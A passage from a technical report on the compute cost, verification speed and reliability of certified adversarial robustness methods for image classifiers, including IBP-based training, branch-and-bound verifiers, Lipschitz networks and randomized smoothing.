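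With these changes, a 160-epoch run took 2.6 hours on the RTX 2080 Ti, about one twentieth of the GPU time of the 2,000-epoch schedule, and reached slightly higher certified accuracy. Ordinary training for 160 epochs would have taken 80 minutes on the same card. Cutting the schedule to 70 epochs lowered certified accuracy by about three points and standard accuracy by about five. Recent work has used schedules of similar length to the 160-epoch run, with 160 epochs for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 240 or 260 at 8/255.

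### Training times on named hardware

*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) reports that SABR took about 238 minutes to train on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 on a desktop PC with one RTX 3090, which is the most useful figure for a small organisation. The figure is a baseline for the paper's own method, CITRUS, which defends against a weaker attacker who must apply the same alteration to many images. For each image, CITRUS trains on small boxes around the alterations that an attack found for the other images in the batch, so a batch of five requires four boxes per image instead of SABR's one.

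Xu and Singh report that SABR is 4.21 times faster than CITRUS. That ratio fits their CITRUS time of 1,004 minutes at radius 2/255, but at 8/255 CITRUS takes 1,185 minutes, five times as long as SABR.

| Method | Dataset and radius | Hardware | Time for one run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP with short warm-up | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RTX 2080 Ti | 2.6 hours | Shi and colleagues |
| SABR | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RTX 3090 | 4.0 hours | Xu and Singh |
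| CITRUS | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RTX 3090 | 19.8 hours | Xu and Singh |
| CITRUS | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | RTX 3090 | 59.7 hours | Xu and Singh |
| AD-CERT | MNIST, 0.3 | part of an A100 | 1.1 hours | Melis and colleagues |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | part of an A100 | 4.4 hours | Melis and colleagues |
| AD-CERT | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | part of an A100 | 24.9 hours | Melis and colleagues |

The A100 is a data-centre card, and Melis and colleagues used a partition of it with 40 GB of memory. The schedules and numbers of attack steps also differ between rows, so the table shows the scale of the compute required but can't be used to rank the methods. All of these runs fit on one GPU, and most finish overnight.

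### The cost of finding good settings

A single run is enough only if the developer already knows the right settings, which vary widely between problems. In the search by Kaulen and colleagues, good values of α for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 were 0.001 to 0.002 at radius 2/255 and roughly 0.2 to 0.5 at 8/255. A value copied from one radius to the other would be off by a factor of a hundred or more. SABR's best box sizes shifted similarly. A hospital or factory with its own images has no published values to copy.

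Kaulen and colleagues tuned 14 settings for SABR, including the learning rate, the length of the warm-up and the strength of the attack. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. Each search had three runs of 100 trials, which is normal for the field, as the earlier CTBENCH comparison used up to 250.

If each of the 300 trials took 238 minutes on an RTX 3090, the search would take an estimated 1,190 hours on one card, or about seven weeks.

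The measured time was shorter than the estimate because the hardware was faster. The SABR search for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 took 297 hours on an H100, a current data-centre GPU. Each trial took about an hour, including a quick check of certified accuracy with incomplete verifiers. This was about four times the speed assumed for the RTX 3090, though Kaulen and colleagues also used larger batches to make better use of the H100. On TinyImageNet, the SABR search took 1,495 hours, or about nine weeks, on one H100.

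Smaller searches give most of the benefit. Kaulen and colleagues scored each search by the area under its curve of achievable standard and certified accuracies. For SABR at 8/255, a search with 50 trials per run reached 97% of the final area and would take about three and a half weeks on the RTX 3090. With 20 trials per run, it reached 91% and would take about ten days. Stopping early was riskier on TinyImageNet, where SABR still improved by 9% after the first 50 trials per run.

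A developer with good starting settings can get by with an even smaller search. Kaulen and colleagues took published MTL-IBP settings for CIFAR-10 and varied only α, trying 20 values. The results were competitive with the full search, although the full search found some better networks at 2/255. At 238 minutes each, 20 runs take a little over three days. Melis and colleagues also avoided a large search by starting from known MTL-IBP settings and adjusting α by hand, while monitoring how many ReLUs remained undecided and how many images interval bounds could certify. Both shortcuts rely on someone else's earlier search on the same dataset, so a new dataset may need more trials.

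### Repeating the run with different seeds

A number called the seed sets a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training images, so two runs that differ only in seed produce different networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much this changes the number of certificates. They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. Within each group only the seed differed, and training stopped once a network reached a set accuracy. A complete verifier then spent up to five minutes on each of 100 test images.

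The MNIST networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At radius 0.007, however, the verifier certified 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Certification results varied less among the Mars networks, with a standard deviation of at most 11.8 points. Le and Cao also checked whether seeds that did well on the first 50 images did well on the other 50. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but fell to 0.31 on the Mars images. Each image changes the result for its half by two points, so noise may explain some of the weak correlation.

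Le and Cao conclude that the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness are unconvincing, since nearly all are smaller than this spread. But their networks had ordinary training, which does nothing to control the bounds. With certified training the spread is far smaller:

| Training | Runs | Standard deviation of certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MNIST at 0.007 | 10 | 28.9 points | Le and Cao |
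| IBP, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 5 | 0.32 points | Shi and colleagues |
| AD-CERT, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 3 | 0.15 points | Melis and colleagues |
| CC-DIST, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 3 | 0.32 points | Melis and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 3 | 0.90 points | Melis and colleagues |

A seven-point improvement is well outside this range, but a half-point difference between two certified methods could easily come from the random seed. Le and Cao's worry fully applies to a team that trains a network normally and hopes to certify it afterwards.

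Repeating certified training with different seeds adds little time if it is done only at the end of the search. Three SABR runs take 12 hours on the RTX 3090, about 1% of the seven-week search, whereas running every trial three times would lengthen the search to 21 weeks. Kaulen and colleagues considered that infeasible and trained each candidate once during the search. When they later retrained the winners on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with three seeds, some were worse than others on both accuracies, so their selection had been partly luck. Retraining five finalists three times each would take two and a half days and would catch most such cases.

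### What happens with larger images

Convolutional layers repeat the same calculation at every position in an image, so their computing time should grow with the number of pixels. The search times from Kaulen and colleagues support this. TinyImageNet has twice as many training images as CIFAR-10 and four times as many pixels per image, so a search with the same number of epochs should take eight times as long. The IBP search took 7.9 times as long, and the SABR and MTL-IBP searches took about 6.6 times as long.

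A 512 by 512 pixel image has 256 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. If training time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, the 238-minute SABR run would take an estimated 1,015 hours, or six weeks, for one network trained on 50,000 images, as in CIFAR-10. With 5,000 images and the same number of epochs, it would take about four days. At 224 by 224 pixels, which is 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, a run with 50,000 images would take about eight days.

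Memory is a harder limit than time. For each CIFAR-10 image, the convolutional layers of CNN7 produce about 229,000 values. Storing a lower and an upper bound for each, at four bytes per number, takes about 0.23 GB for a batch of 128 images. At 512 by 512 pixels, the same batch needs 60 GB, and an RTX 3090 has only 24 GB. Training also stores other intermediate values. Gradient accumulation reduces the memory needed for a batch by processing it in small groups and adding up the results before changing the weights. Shi and colleagues used it to fit some of their networks on one card. However, batch normalisation then uses averages over fewer images.

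The weights are harder to fit in memory. CNN7's first fully connected layer links every value from the last convolutional layer to 512 units, which takes 16.8 million weights on CIFAR-10. At 512 by 512 pixels, this becomes 4.3 billion weights, or 17 GB. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, also stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight, which brings the total to 69 GB before the first image is loaded. Smaller batches don't reduce this total, so the network itself has to change. For TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues made the last convolutional layer skip every other position, which reduced the fully connected layer to a quarter of its size. A 512-pixel image would need much more shrinking inside the network, and CNN7's published accuracies might not hold for the modified version.

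### The price of rented time

For an organisation that owns its GPU, the main drawback is the wait. One that rents can use the price of an H100 as a guide. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), published by the rental provider Akash and updated in November, gives $2.73 per hour on Akash and a market median near $3.39. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists a higher price of $5.97 per hour for reserved blocks from Amazon.

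The table uses H100 hours. Multiplying RTX 3090 hours by $2.73, the hourly price of a much faster card, would overstate the costs, giving $3,250 for the estimated 1,190 hours of searching and $2,770 for the 1,015 hours for one 512-pixel network. The table's last two rows multiply the measured times by 256 and do not account for the memory problem.

| SABR at radius 8/255 | H100 hours | At $2.73 | At $5.97 |
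|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 run | 1 | $3 | $6 |
| Search of 300 trials, CIFAR-10 | 297 | $810 | $1,770 |
| One run at 512 × 512 (estimate) | 253 | $690 | $1,510 |
| Search of 300 trials at 512 × 512 (estimate) | 76,000 | $207,000 | $454,000 |

Cost is therefore a minor obstacle to training on small images, and training a single large network is still affordable. A full search at 512 by 512 pixels is too expensive for a small organisation and would take almost nine years on one H100. GPU rental prices also change quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly rate on one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, when on-demand capacity was sold out.

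### Pre-training and other ways to reduce the cost

The certified training recipes described here start from random weights, usually with the initialisation from Shi and colleagues. In most computer vision work, a small team would save time by fine-tuning a pre-trained network on its own images instead. An ordinary pre-trained network can already classify, but its interval bounds are loose, and tightening them takes up much of the certified training schedule. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues spend 80 of 160 epochs raising ε, and pre-trained weights would probably leave most of that work to do. Kaulen and colleagues allowed up to five epochs of ordinary training at the start, and their best MTL-IBP settings at 2/255 used four or five, so a little pre-training seems to help accuracy without saving much time.

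With AD-CERT and CC-DIST, a team with its own images has to train the teacher first, which adds GPU time. However, a short training run is enough for the teacher. Melis and colleagues compared teachers trained for 30 and 240 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the same type of attack. AD-CERT certified 35.61% of images with the 30-epoch teacher and 35.21% with the 240-epoch teacher.

A smaller network or a simpler loss saves more time. The SABR search at 2/255 took 227 hours with CNN7 but 111 with CNN5, a five-layer version of it, and a few CNN5 networks trained with MTL-IBP or CROWN-IBP were among the best that Kaulen and colleagues found for those methods. Plain IBP needs no attack, and its search at 8/255 took 159 hours, compared with 297 for SABR. The methods reached broadly similar accuracies at that radius, so a team with one GPU could reasonably begin with IBP.

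## Certifying each image while the system runs

An organisation trains a network once, but it has to run the verifier again for every image. When an image arrives, the network computes its scores and predicts the class *k* with the highest one. The verifier then looks for a lower limit on the margin of *k* over each rival class *i* that holds for every image within ε of the one that arrived:

accept *k* if the lower limit on f_k(x′) − f_i(x′) is above zero for every rival *i*

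A network that sorts castings into "crack" and "sound" needs one such limit, a CIFAR-10 network needs nine, and a TinyImageNet network needs 199. If any limit is zero or negative, the system abstains.

The perturbation set surrounds the image that enters the network, which may be a shrunken copy of the camera's photograph. If the software shrinks photographs by averaging neighbouring pixels, a change of at most ε in the photograph causes a change of at most ε in the copy, so the certificate covers the photograph too. Bicubic resizing gives some pixels negative weights and can enlarge a change, so the certificate may not cover changes of up to ε in the photograph.

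### From interval bounds to branch and bound

The verifier can use interval bounds (IBP), linear bounds (CROWN) or branch and bound, in increasing order of strength and cost. (Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing get their certificates in other ways.) A small example separates all three. Suppose a hidden value *z* ranges from −1 to 2 over the perturbation set, and the margin is

ReLU(z) − 0.5 · ReLU(z + 1) + 0.7

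The margin is never below 0.2, so the prediction is stable. But interval bound propagation (IBP) combines the smallest value of the first ReLU, 0, with the largest value of the second, 3, which gives a lower bound on the margin of 0 − 1.5 + 0.7 = −0.8.

The second ReLU is on over the whole input range, so CROWN replaces it with z + 1. The first ReLU can be on or off because its input ranges from −1 to 2, and CROWN uses *z* as its lower bound. The margin is then at least 0.5z + 0.2, which is −0.3 at z = −1. This bound is tighter than −0.8, but it proves nothing because it is still negative.

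Branch and bound splits the problem at *z* = 0. Where *z* is positive, the first ReLU passes it through and the margin is 0.5*z* + 0.2. Where *z* is negative, the first ReLU outputs zero and the margin is 0.2 − 0.5*z*. The margin is at least 0.2 in both cases, which proves that the prediction is stable.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier behind most of the results below, tries something cheaper before it splits. Any line *az* with a slope *a* between 0 and 1 is a valid lower expression for an undecided ReLU, and the program adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final limit. In the example, a slope of 0.5 gives a limit of exactly 0.2 without any split. In a network with thousands of undecided ReLUs, the best slopes often still leave a gap, and then the program has to split.

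A running system should try the checks in order of increasing computation and stop at the first proof. Kaulen and colleagues did this during their search for good settings, using IBP, then CROWN-IBP, then CROWN. A short attack is also worth running before branch and bound, because one adversarial example inside the set means no proof exists.

### How long each check takes

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* gives the most detailed timings for interval and linear bounds, and introduces a program called SCEPTER. Other bounding programs work out how to store and combine the intermediate limits during every analysis, although this depends mostly on the network's architecture and hardly on the image. SCEPTER does that work once and reuses the resulting code, which suits a deployed system because only the images change.

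The table gives SCEPTER's times per image on an A100. DeepPoly uses the same kind of linear bounds as CROWN, with a backward pass for every layer. ResNets are deeper networks with shortcut connections between layers.

| Network | Units | Images per batch | IBP | CROWN-IBP | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 4,852 | 100 | 0.026 ms | 0.047 ms | 0.12 ms |
| Large convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 10 | 0.52 ms | 0.79 ms | 16 ms |
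| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 172,296 | 1 | 17 ms | 33 ms | 2.0 s |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 286,820 | 1 | 18 ms | 30 ms | 1.7 s |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 558,080 | 1 | 79 ms | 86 ms | 8.0 s |
| VGG-16, 224 × 224 photographs | 13.6 million | 1 | 2.4 s | 2.4 s | 15 min |

The times in the first row, hundredths of a millisecond per image, are averages over a batch, and an image processed alone takes longer. For one small MNIST architecture, IBP took 0.021 milliseconds per image in batches of 100 and 0.193 in batches of ten, so a batch of either size took about 2 milliseconds. A system that receives one image at a time would probably wait nearly 2 milliseconds for each.

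SCEPTER's 44 networks do not include CNN7, which has about 230,000 units on CIFAR-10 and falls between the TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 ResNets in size. Going by size alone, IBP and CROWN-IBP should take tens of milliseconds per image, and full CROWN up to about two seconds. Full CROWN may well be faster than that, since CNN7 has fewer layers. Older software is slower. On the large convolutional network in the table, auto_LiRPA, the library inside α,β-CROWN, took 12.7 milliseconds per image for IBP and 56 milliseconds for linear bounds.

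Branch and bound takes far longer. Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the best CNN7 networks from their search, using one H100 and 14 processor cores, with a limit of 1,000 seconds (almost 17 minutes) per image. The averages were:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 47 s | 12 s | 37 s |
| SABR | 52 s | 16 s | 46 s |
| CROWN-IBP | 27 s | 9 s | 15 s |
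| IBP | 7 s | 14 s | 16 s |

A small share of the images accounts for most of this time. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit to 100 seconds, the total for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They describe this as a more than tenfold reduction, but their hours fell by factors of 6.3 and 7.0. The trade-off curves between standard and certified accuracy stayed nearly the same. On TinyImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds to keep the curves similar, and the hours fell by 43% and 50%.

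The MTL-IBP totals cover ten networks, each tested on 10,000 images, so lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds saved about 40 seconds per image and left an average of 7.5 seconds. The lower limit can save at most 900 seconds on any image, so at least 4.4% of images were still unresolved after 100 seconds. Each of those used the full 100 seconds, so they made up at most 7.5% of the total. Allowing the other 15 minutes can therefore add certificates for only a few images in a hundred.

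The average time per image would be somewhat higher in a running system. On a benchmark, an image that the network misclassifies needs no search, because the unaltered image already violates the property. A deployed system has no labels to identify wrong predictions, so it has to check them all. With standard accuracy near 80%, the average would rise from 7.5 seconds to about nine if wrong predictions take as long to check as right ones. One H100 could then check some 9,000 images a day. That may be enough for a system that can tolerate delays, but branch and bound is too slow wherever each image needs an answer within a second.

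### What verifiers handled in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark made from networks like these. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN had first been run on each network with 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on about 1.3% of images for the two networks at radius 8/255, on 6.6% for CNN7 at 2/255 and on 14.3% for a wider version of CNN7 at 2/255. The wider network had higher standard accuracy than CNN7 (85.4% against 83.5%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3% against 66.0%). Its extra timeouts could account for the whole drop in certified accuracy, so it may be just as robust but harder to verify.

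The competition used 60 images from this set, of which 18 had previously timed out and 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples, and the runner-up settled 33. The rules allow at most six hours for a whole benchmark, an average of six minutes per image.

Verifiers can also handle deeper networks that are trained with verification in mind. On two ResNets for CIFAR-100, with 17 and 19 convolutional layers, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 images within 100 seconds each. The benchmark's designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could certify, so this was the harder part of the test set. Vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, appear in the competition only as small models with two or three layers and standard accuracy around 60% on CIFAR-10.

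Networks as large as those many developers use remain difficult to certify. In the SCEPTER experiments, α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50, which has 2.9 million units, and out of time on VGG-16. SCEPTER completed both with linear bounds, but the certified radii were only one to two hundredths of a grey level, too small to cover any change a camera or an attacker would make to an image.

The competition also gives some idea of how far an operator can trust these programs. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances in the main track, with one incorrect result. Vibecheck and PyRAT, in second and third place, had none, while NeuralSAT, in fourth, had 94. These counts include counterexamples that a program claimed to have found but didn't supply. The published counts don't separate false counterexamples from false proofs. In a running system, a false counterexample only causes an unnecessary abstention,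 but a false proof lets an unstable prediction through with a certificate.

α,β-CROWN had a fixed overhead of 5.6 seconds even on the simplest networks, so an operator would want to keep the program loaded between images.

### Certified accuracy when the check must be fast

Most headline certified accuracies depend on a slow verifier. To test whether their software reproduced earlier results, Kaulen and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks with published settings and certified them with CROWN alone:

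| Training | Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified by CROWN | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 80.0% | 50.1% | 68.8% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.7% | 46.3% | 64.1% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.4% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 67.3% | 54.0% | 57.8% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.3% | 32.3% | 38.1% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 51.7% | 34.5% | 38.8% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.0% | 33.6% | 36.9% |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 46.8% | 33.1% | 35.7% |

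The original publications, which used complete verifiers, reported certified accuracies of 63.2% for MTL-IBP and 62.8% for SABR at 2/255. Branch and bound therefore adds roughly 13 points for MTL-IBP and 17 for SABR. It could add no more than about four points for IBP and CROWN-IBP, because their accuracy under attack is only that far above the accuracy CROWN already certifies. MTL-IBP and SABR therefore lead by five to ten points with a complete verifier, but trail by three to eight with CROWN alone.

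For a team that needs a fast check at 2/255, the choice between MTL-IBP and an older method such as CROWN-IBP depends on what happens to images without a certificate. If a person examines every one of them from scratch, the number of correct predictions with certificates matters most, and CROWN-IBP provides four more per hundred images than MTL-IBP. If the system still shows the uncertified prediction as a suggestion, or falls back on it when nobody is available, standard accuracy also matters, and MTL-IBP is right on 80 images in a hundred, compared with 67 for CROWN-IBP. For most purposes, four more fast certificates don't make up for 13 fewer correct predictions. SABR is harder to justify here because it has about the same standard accuracy as MTL-IBP and fewer fast certificates.

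The choice is much simpler at 8/255. CROWN certifies the most images for SABR, which is also more accurate than IBP and CROWN-IBP. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is about two points lower than SABR's, but its standard accuracy is nearly three points higher. For SABR, CROWN alone comes within a point of the 35.1% that the original publication reported with a complete verifier, so the slower verifier adds little at this radius.

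These figures come from settings that earlier researchers had mostly chosen for a slow verifier. A developer can instead tune for the fast check, for instance by raising α in MTL-IBP to give interval bounds more weight in training. Candidate networks should be scored with the same verifier that will run in deployment. Kaulen and colleagues compared how their best networks ranked under CROWN and under complete verification, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order. For MTL-IBP, the correlation was 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255, where the best network under one verifier could easily be mediocre under the other. They argue that the field should aim for networks that take little compute to verify, rather than keep extending time limits to gain extra certificates.

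### Abstentions and certified mistakes

The abstention rate is the share of images that receive no certificate. Subtracting the certified accuracy from 100% overstates this rate, because some wrong predictions also receive certificates and certified accuracy doesn't count them.

A certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, so the system also certifies a wrong prediction when the network favors it by a wide enough margin. If a hairline crack barely shows in the photograph, "sound" may score higher than "crack" for every image in the perturbation set, and the system accepts a cracked part. A better verifier would only certify more of these wrong predictions.

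Standard and certified accuracy together don't show how often this happens. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255 with CROWN as the check, they determine only the first row of this table:

| Prediction | Certificate | No certificate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50.09% | 29.95% | 80.04% |
| Wrong | unknown | unknown | 19.96% |

If no wrong prediction receives a certificate, the system abstains on 49.9% of images and everything it accepts is correct. If every wrong prediction receives one, it abstains on only 30.0%, but 28% of the predictions it accepts are wrong. Plain IBP makes more mistakes, so its range is wider, and its abstention rate could be anywhere from 14% to 47%. It could reach 14% only by certifying all its errors, so a low abstention rate alone is not a reason to choose a system.

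The truth usually lies between these extremes, since wrong predictions tend to have smaller margins. But wrong predictions can still be common among the certified ones, as in the randomized smoothing results of Zargarbashi and colleagues. So a deployer has to fill in the second row of the table, using labelled images from its own camera or scanner that were not used for training or for choosing the settings. This gives the abstention rate, which determines how much work goes to people or to the fallback system, and the error rate among accepted predictions, which determines how much harm gets through.

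Both rates should be reported separately for each class. If only one casting in a hundred has a crack, a network could certify every cracked part as "sound" and still have an error rate of 1% among accepted predictions. The test also needs enough examples of rare classes. If the network certifies none of 300 cracked castings as "sound", the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because zero events in *n* trials are compatible with a rate of up to about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence).

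The measurements should use the same radius, verifier, time limit and hardware as the running system, with images arriving one at a time. The average time is not very informative when a few images take a hundred times as long as the rest. A deployer should measure how long the slowest one per cent take, and count how many extra abstentions result from cutting them off.

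## Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

Interval bounds, linear bounds and branch and bound all track the perturbation set through the network layer by layer. Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing avoid this work. A Lipschitz network has a known limit on how fast its scores can change as the image changes, so computing a certificate takes little more than a subtraction and a division. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and derives a certificate from its predictions on noisy copies of the image.

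Both methods usually measure a change to an image by its Euclidean length, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

‖x′ − x‖ = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

A Euclidean radius limits the combined size of all the pixel changes, so an attacker can make one large change to a single pixel or small changes across the whole image.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

A network has Lipschitz constant L if a change of length r in the image moves its list of scores by a length of at most L × r. Suppose the scores move by a vector v. The margin of class *k* over a rival *i* then changes by v_k − v_i. For a given length of v, this difference is largest when v_k and v_i are equal in size, opposite in sign and the only non-zero entries, which makes it √2 times the length of v. If the margin on the arriving image is m, the margin on any image at distance r is therefore at least

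m − √2 · L · r

This stays positive as long as r is below

R = m / (√2 · L)

The runner-up class has the smallest margin, so it determines the certified radius. For the casting with a margin of 1.5, the certified radius is 1.06 if the network has a Lipschitz constant of L = 1.

The network computes its scores anyway, so the only extra work in certifying an image is to find the two highest, subtract one from the other and divide by a constant. This involves no search, so no image takes a hundred times as long as the rest. The result is a certified radius for each image rather than a yes or no for one radius chosen in advance.

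### Layers that preserve length

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to get by multiplying the layers' constants. The constant of a linear layer is its operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its constant is 1.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers return their input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Using the product would make every certified radius a quarter of what the true constant would give.

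Orthogonal matrices, which include rotations and reflections, avoid this loss because they leave the length of every vector unchanged. A chain of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Many Lipschitz networks also replace the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with MaxMin, which outputs the larger and then the smaller of each pair of values.

The difficulty is to keep the matrices orthogonal while gradient descent changes the weights. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build each matrix from a smaller matrix V of unrestricted weights:

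W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

W reverses the part of a vector in the column space of V and leaves the rest unchanged. This is a reflection, so W is orthogonal for any V with independent columns. For convolutions, the network, called BRONet, applies the formula to each spatial frequency after a Fourier transform.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) store each orthogonal matrix directly and update it by multiplying it by a small rotation. Computing that rotation exactly is slow, but the steps are so small that the first few terms of a series nearly always suffice. To stop the remaining errors from building up, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch. Instead of using convolutions, LipNeXt mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some channels one step up, down, left or right. They proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around,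 preserves length only if it is a shift of this kind, possibly with a change of sign.

### Scale and accuracy

The table gives results for both networks. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. "Generated" means the training set also included synthetic images from a diffusion model. The radii are Euclidean.

| Network | Dataset | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
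|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| BRONet, generated | CIFAR-10 | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated | CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt | TinyImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| BRONet, generated | ImageNet | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | 21.6% |
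| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported |

Hu and colleagues report that, on ImageNet at radius 36/255, LipNeXt leads networks trained without generated images by 3 points of certified accuracy. It leads the BRONet trained with such images by only half a point and has 23 times as many parameters, although its standard accuracy is nearly five points higher. The gain is clearer at radius 1, where a LipNeXt trained for that radius has 22.4% certified and 41.0% standard accuracy, while an earlier, much smaller network has 14.2% certified accuracy. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added only about one point of certified accuracy at either radius.

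Lai and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on a single A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, and used two when they added generated images. One epoch of the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on eight H100s, which would be about 2.4 hours on one if the model fitted in memory. The smaller networks are the realistic choice for an organisation with one GPU.

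### How rounding and bugs can void a certificate

The formula for R holds only if L is a true upper bound. If a program underestimates L, it overstates every radius. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that a published certifier by Leino and colleagues could fail in this way.

Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but a bug made the certifier compute a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. The certifier reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, yet they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. A second bug let the certifier certify an image at any radius when all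 classes had the same score.

A third fault came from rounding alone. With very small weights, the computed Lipschitz constant became exactly zero, and dividing a margin by zero gives an infinite radius. In 32-bit arithmetic, squaring 10⁻²³ already gives zero.

Even a correct program can underestimate L if it uses power iteration, the common way to compute the operator norm of a matrix M. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by MᵀM and measures how much M stretches the result, so it approaches the true norm from below. For example, a matrix that multiplies one value by 3 and leaves another unchanged has norm 3. Starting from (1, 1), power iteration gives 2.24, then 2.98. Stopping at the first value would overstate every radius by about a third.

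Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead, which approaches the norm from above. The first estimate is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. The second does the same for MᵀM, then takes another square root to undo the multiplication. For the same matrix, the estimates are 3.16 and 3.01. Their certifier calculates with exact fractions, and they wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code.

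The constants need computing only once per network. After that, the certifier takes about 8 milliseconds per output on a 2021 laptop, including reading and printing text, whatever the size of the model. It is almost as precise as the unverified program, certifying 95.74% of MNIST predictions at radius 0.3 compared with 95.76%. But it accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added in each layer), which limits accuracy on harder images. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 57.7% standard accuracy and 35.95% certified accuracy at radius 0.141, and computing its constants took hours. BRONet certifies about twice as many images at that radius.

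Rounding inside the network, which Szász and colleagues exploited, remains a problem. If rounding can shift each score by up to η, the margin may be wrong by 2η on the incoming image and by another 2η on the altered one. A safe radius is then (m − 4η)/(√2 · L). With η = 0.01, the casting's radius falls from 1.06 to 1.03. Proving a value for η is hard, and η is larger in low-precision formats. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so an operator would do better to run the certified network at higher precision.

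Lai and colleagues point out that two earlier kinds of orthogonal layer rely on iterative approximation and can end up with a Lipschitz constant L above 1. Anyone deploying a Lipschitz network should therefore recompute an upper bound on L from the final weights rather than assume that L = 1 by design.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no special layers. The system makes many copies of the arriving image and adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. It runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and counts the votes. A small first batch picks the candidate class, and a larger second batch estimates its share of the vote, p. The certificate applies to the outcome of the vote, not to the classifier's answer on the image without noise. If p is above one half, no change shorter than

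R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and 90% of the vote, it is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The formula is easiest to see for a classifier whose two classes meet at a flat boundary. If the image lies at distance d from the boundary, a noisy copy stays on the right side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), so d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Moving the image straight to the boundary ties the vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no classifier with the same p can lose its majority when the image moves less than d. The result therefore doesn't depend on the network's size or design.

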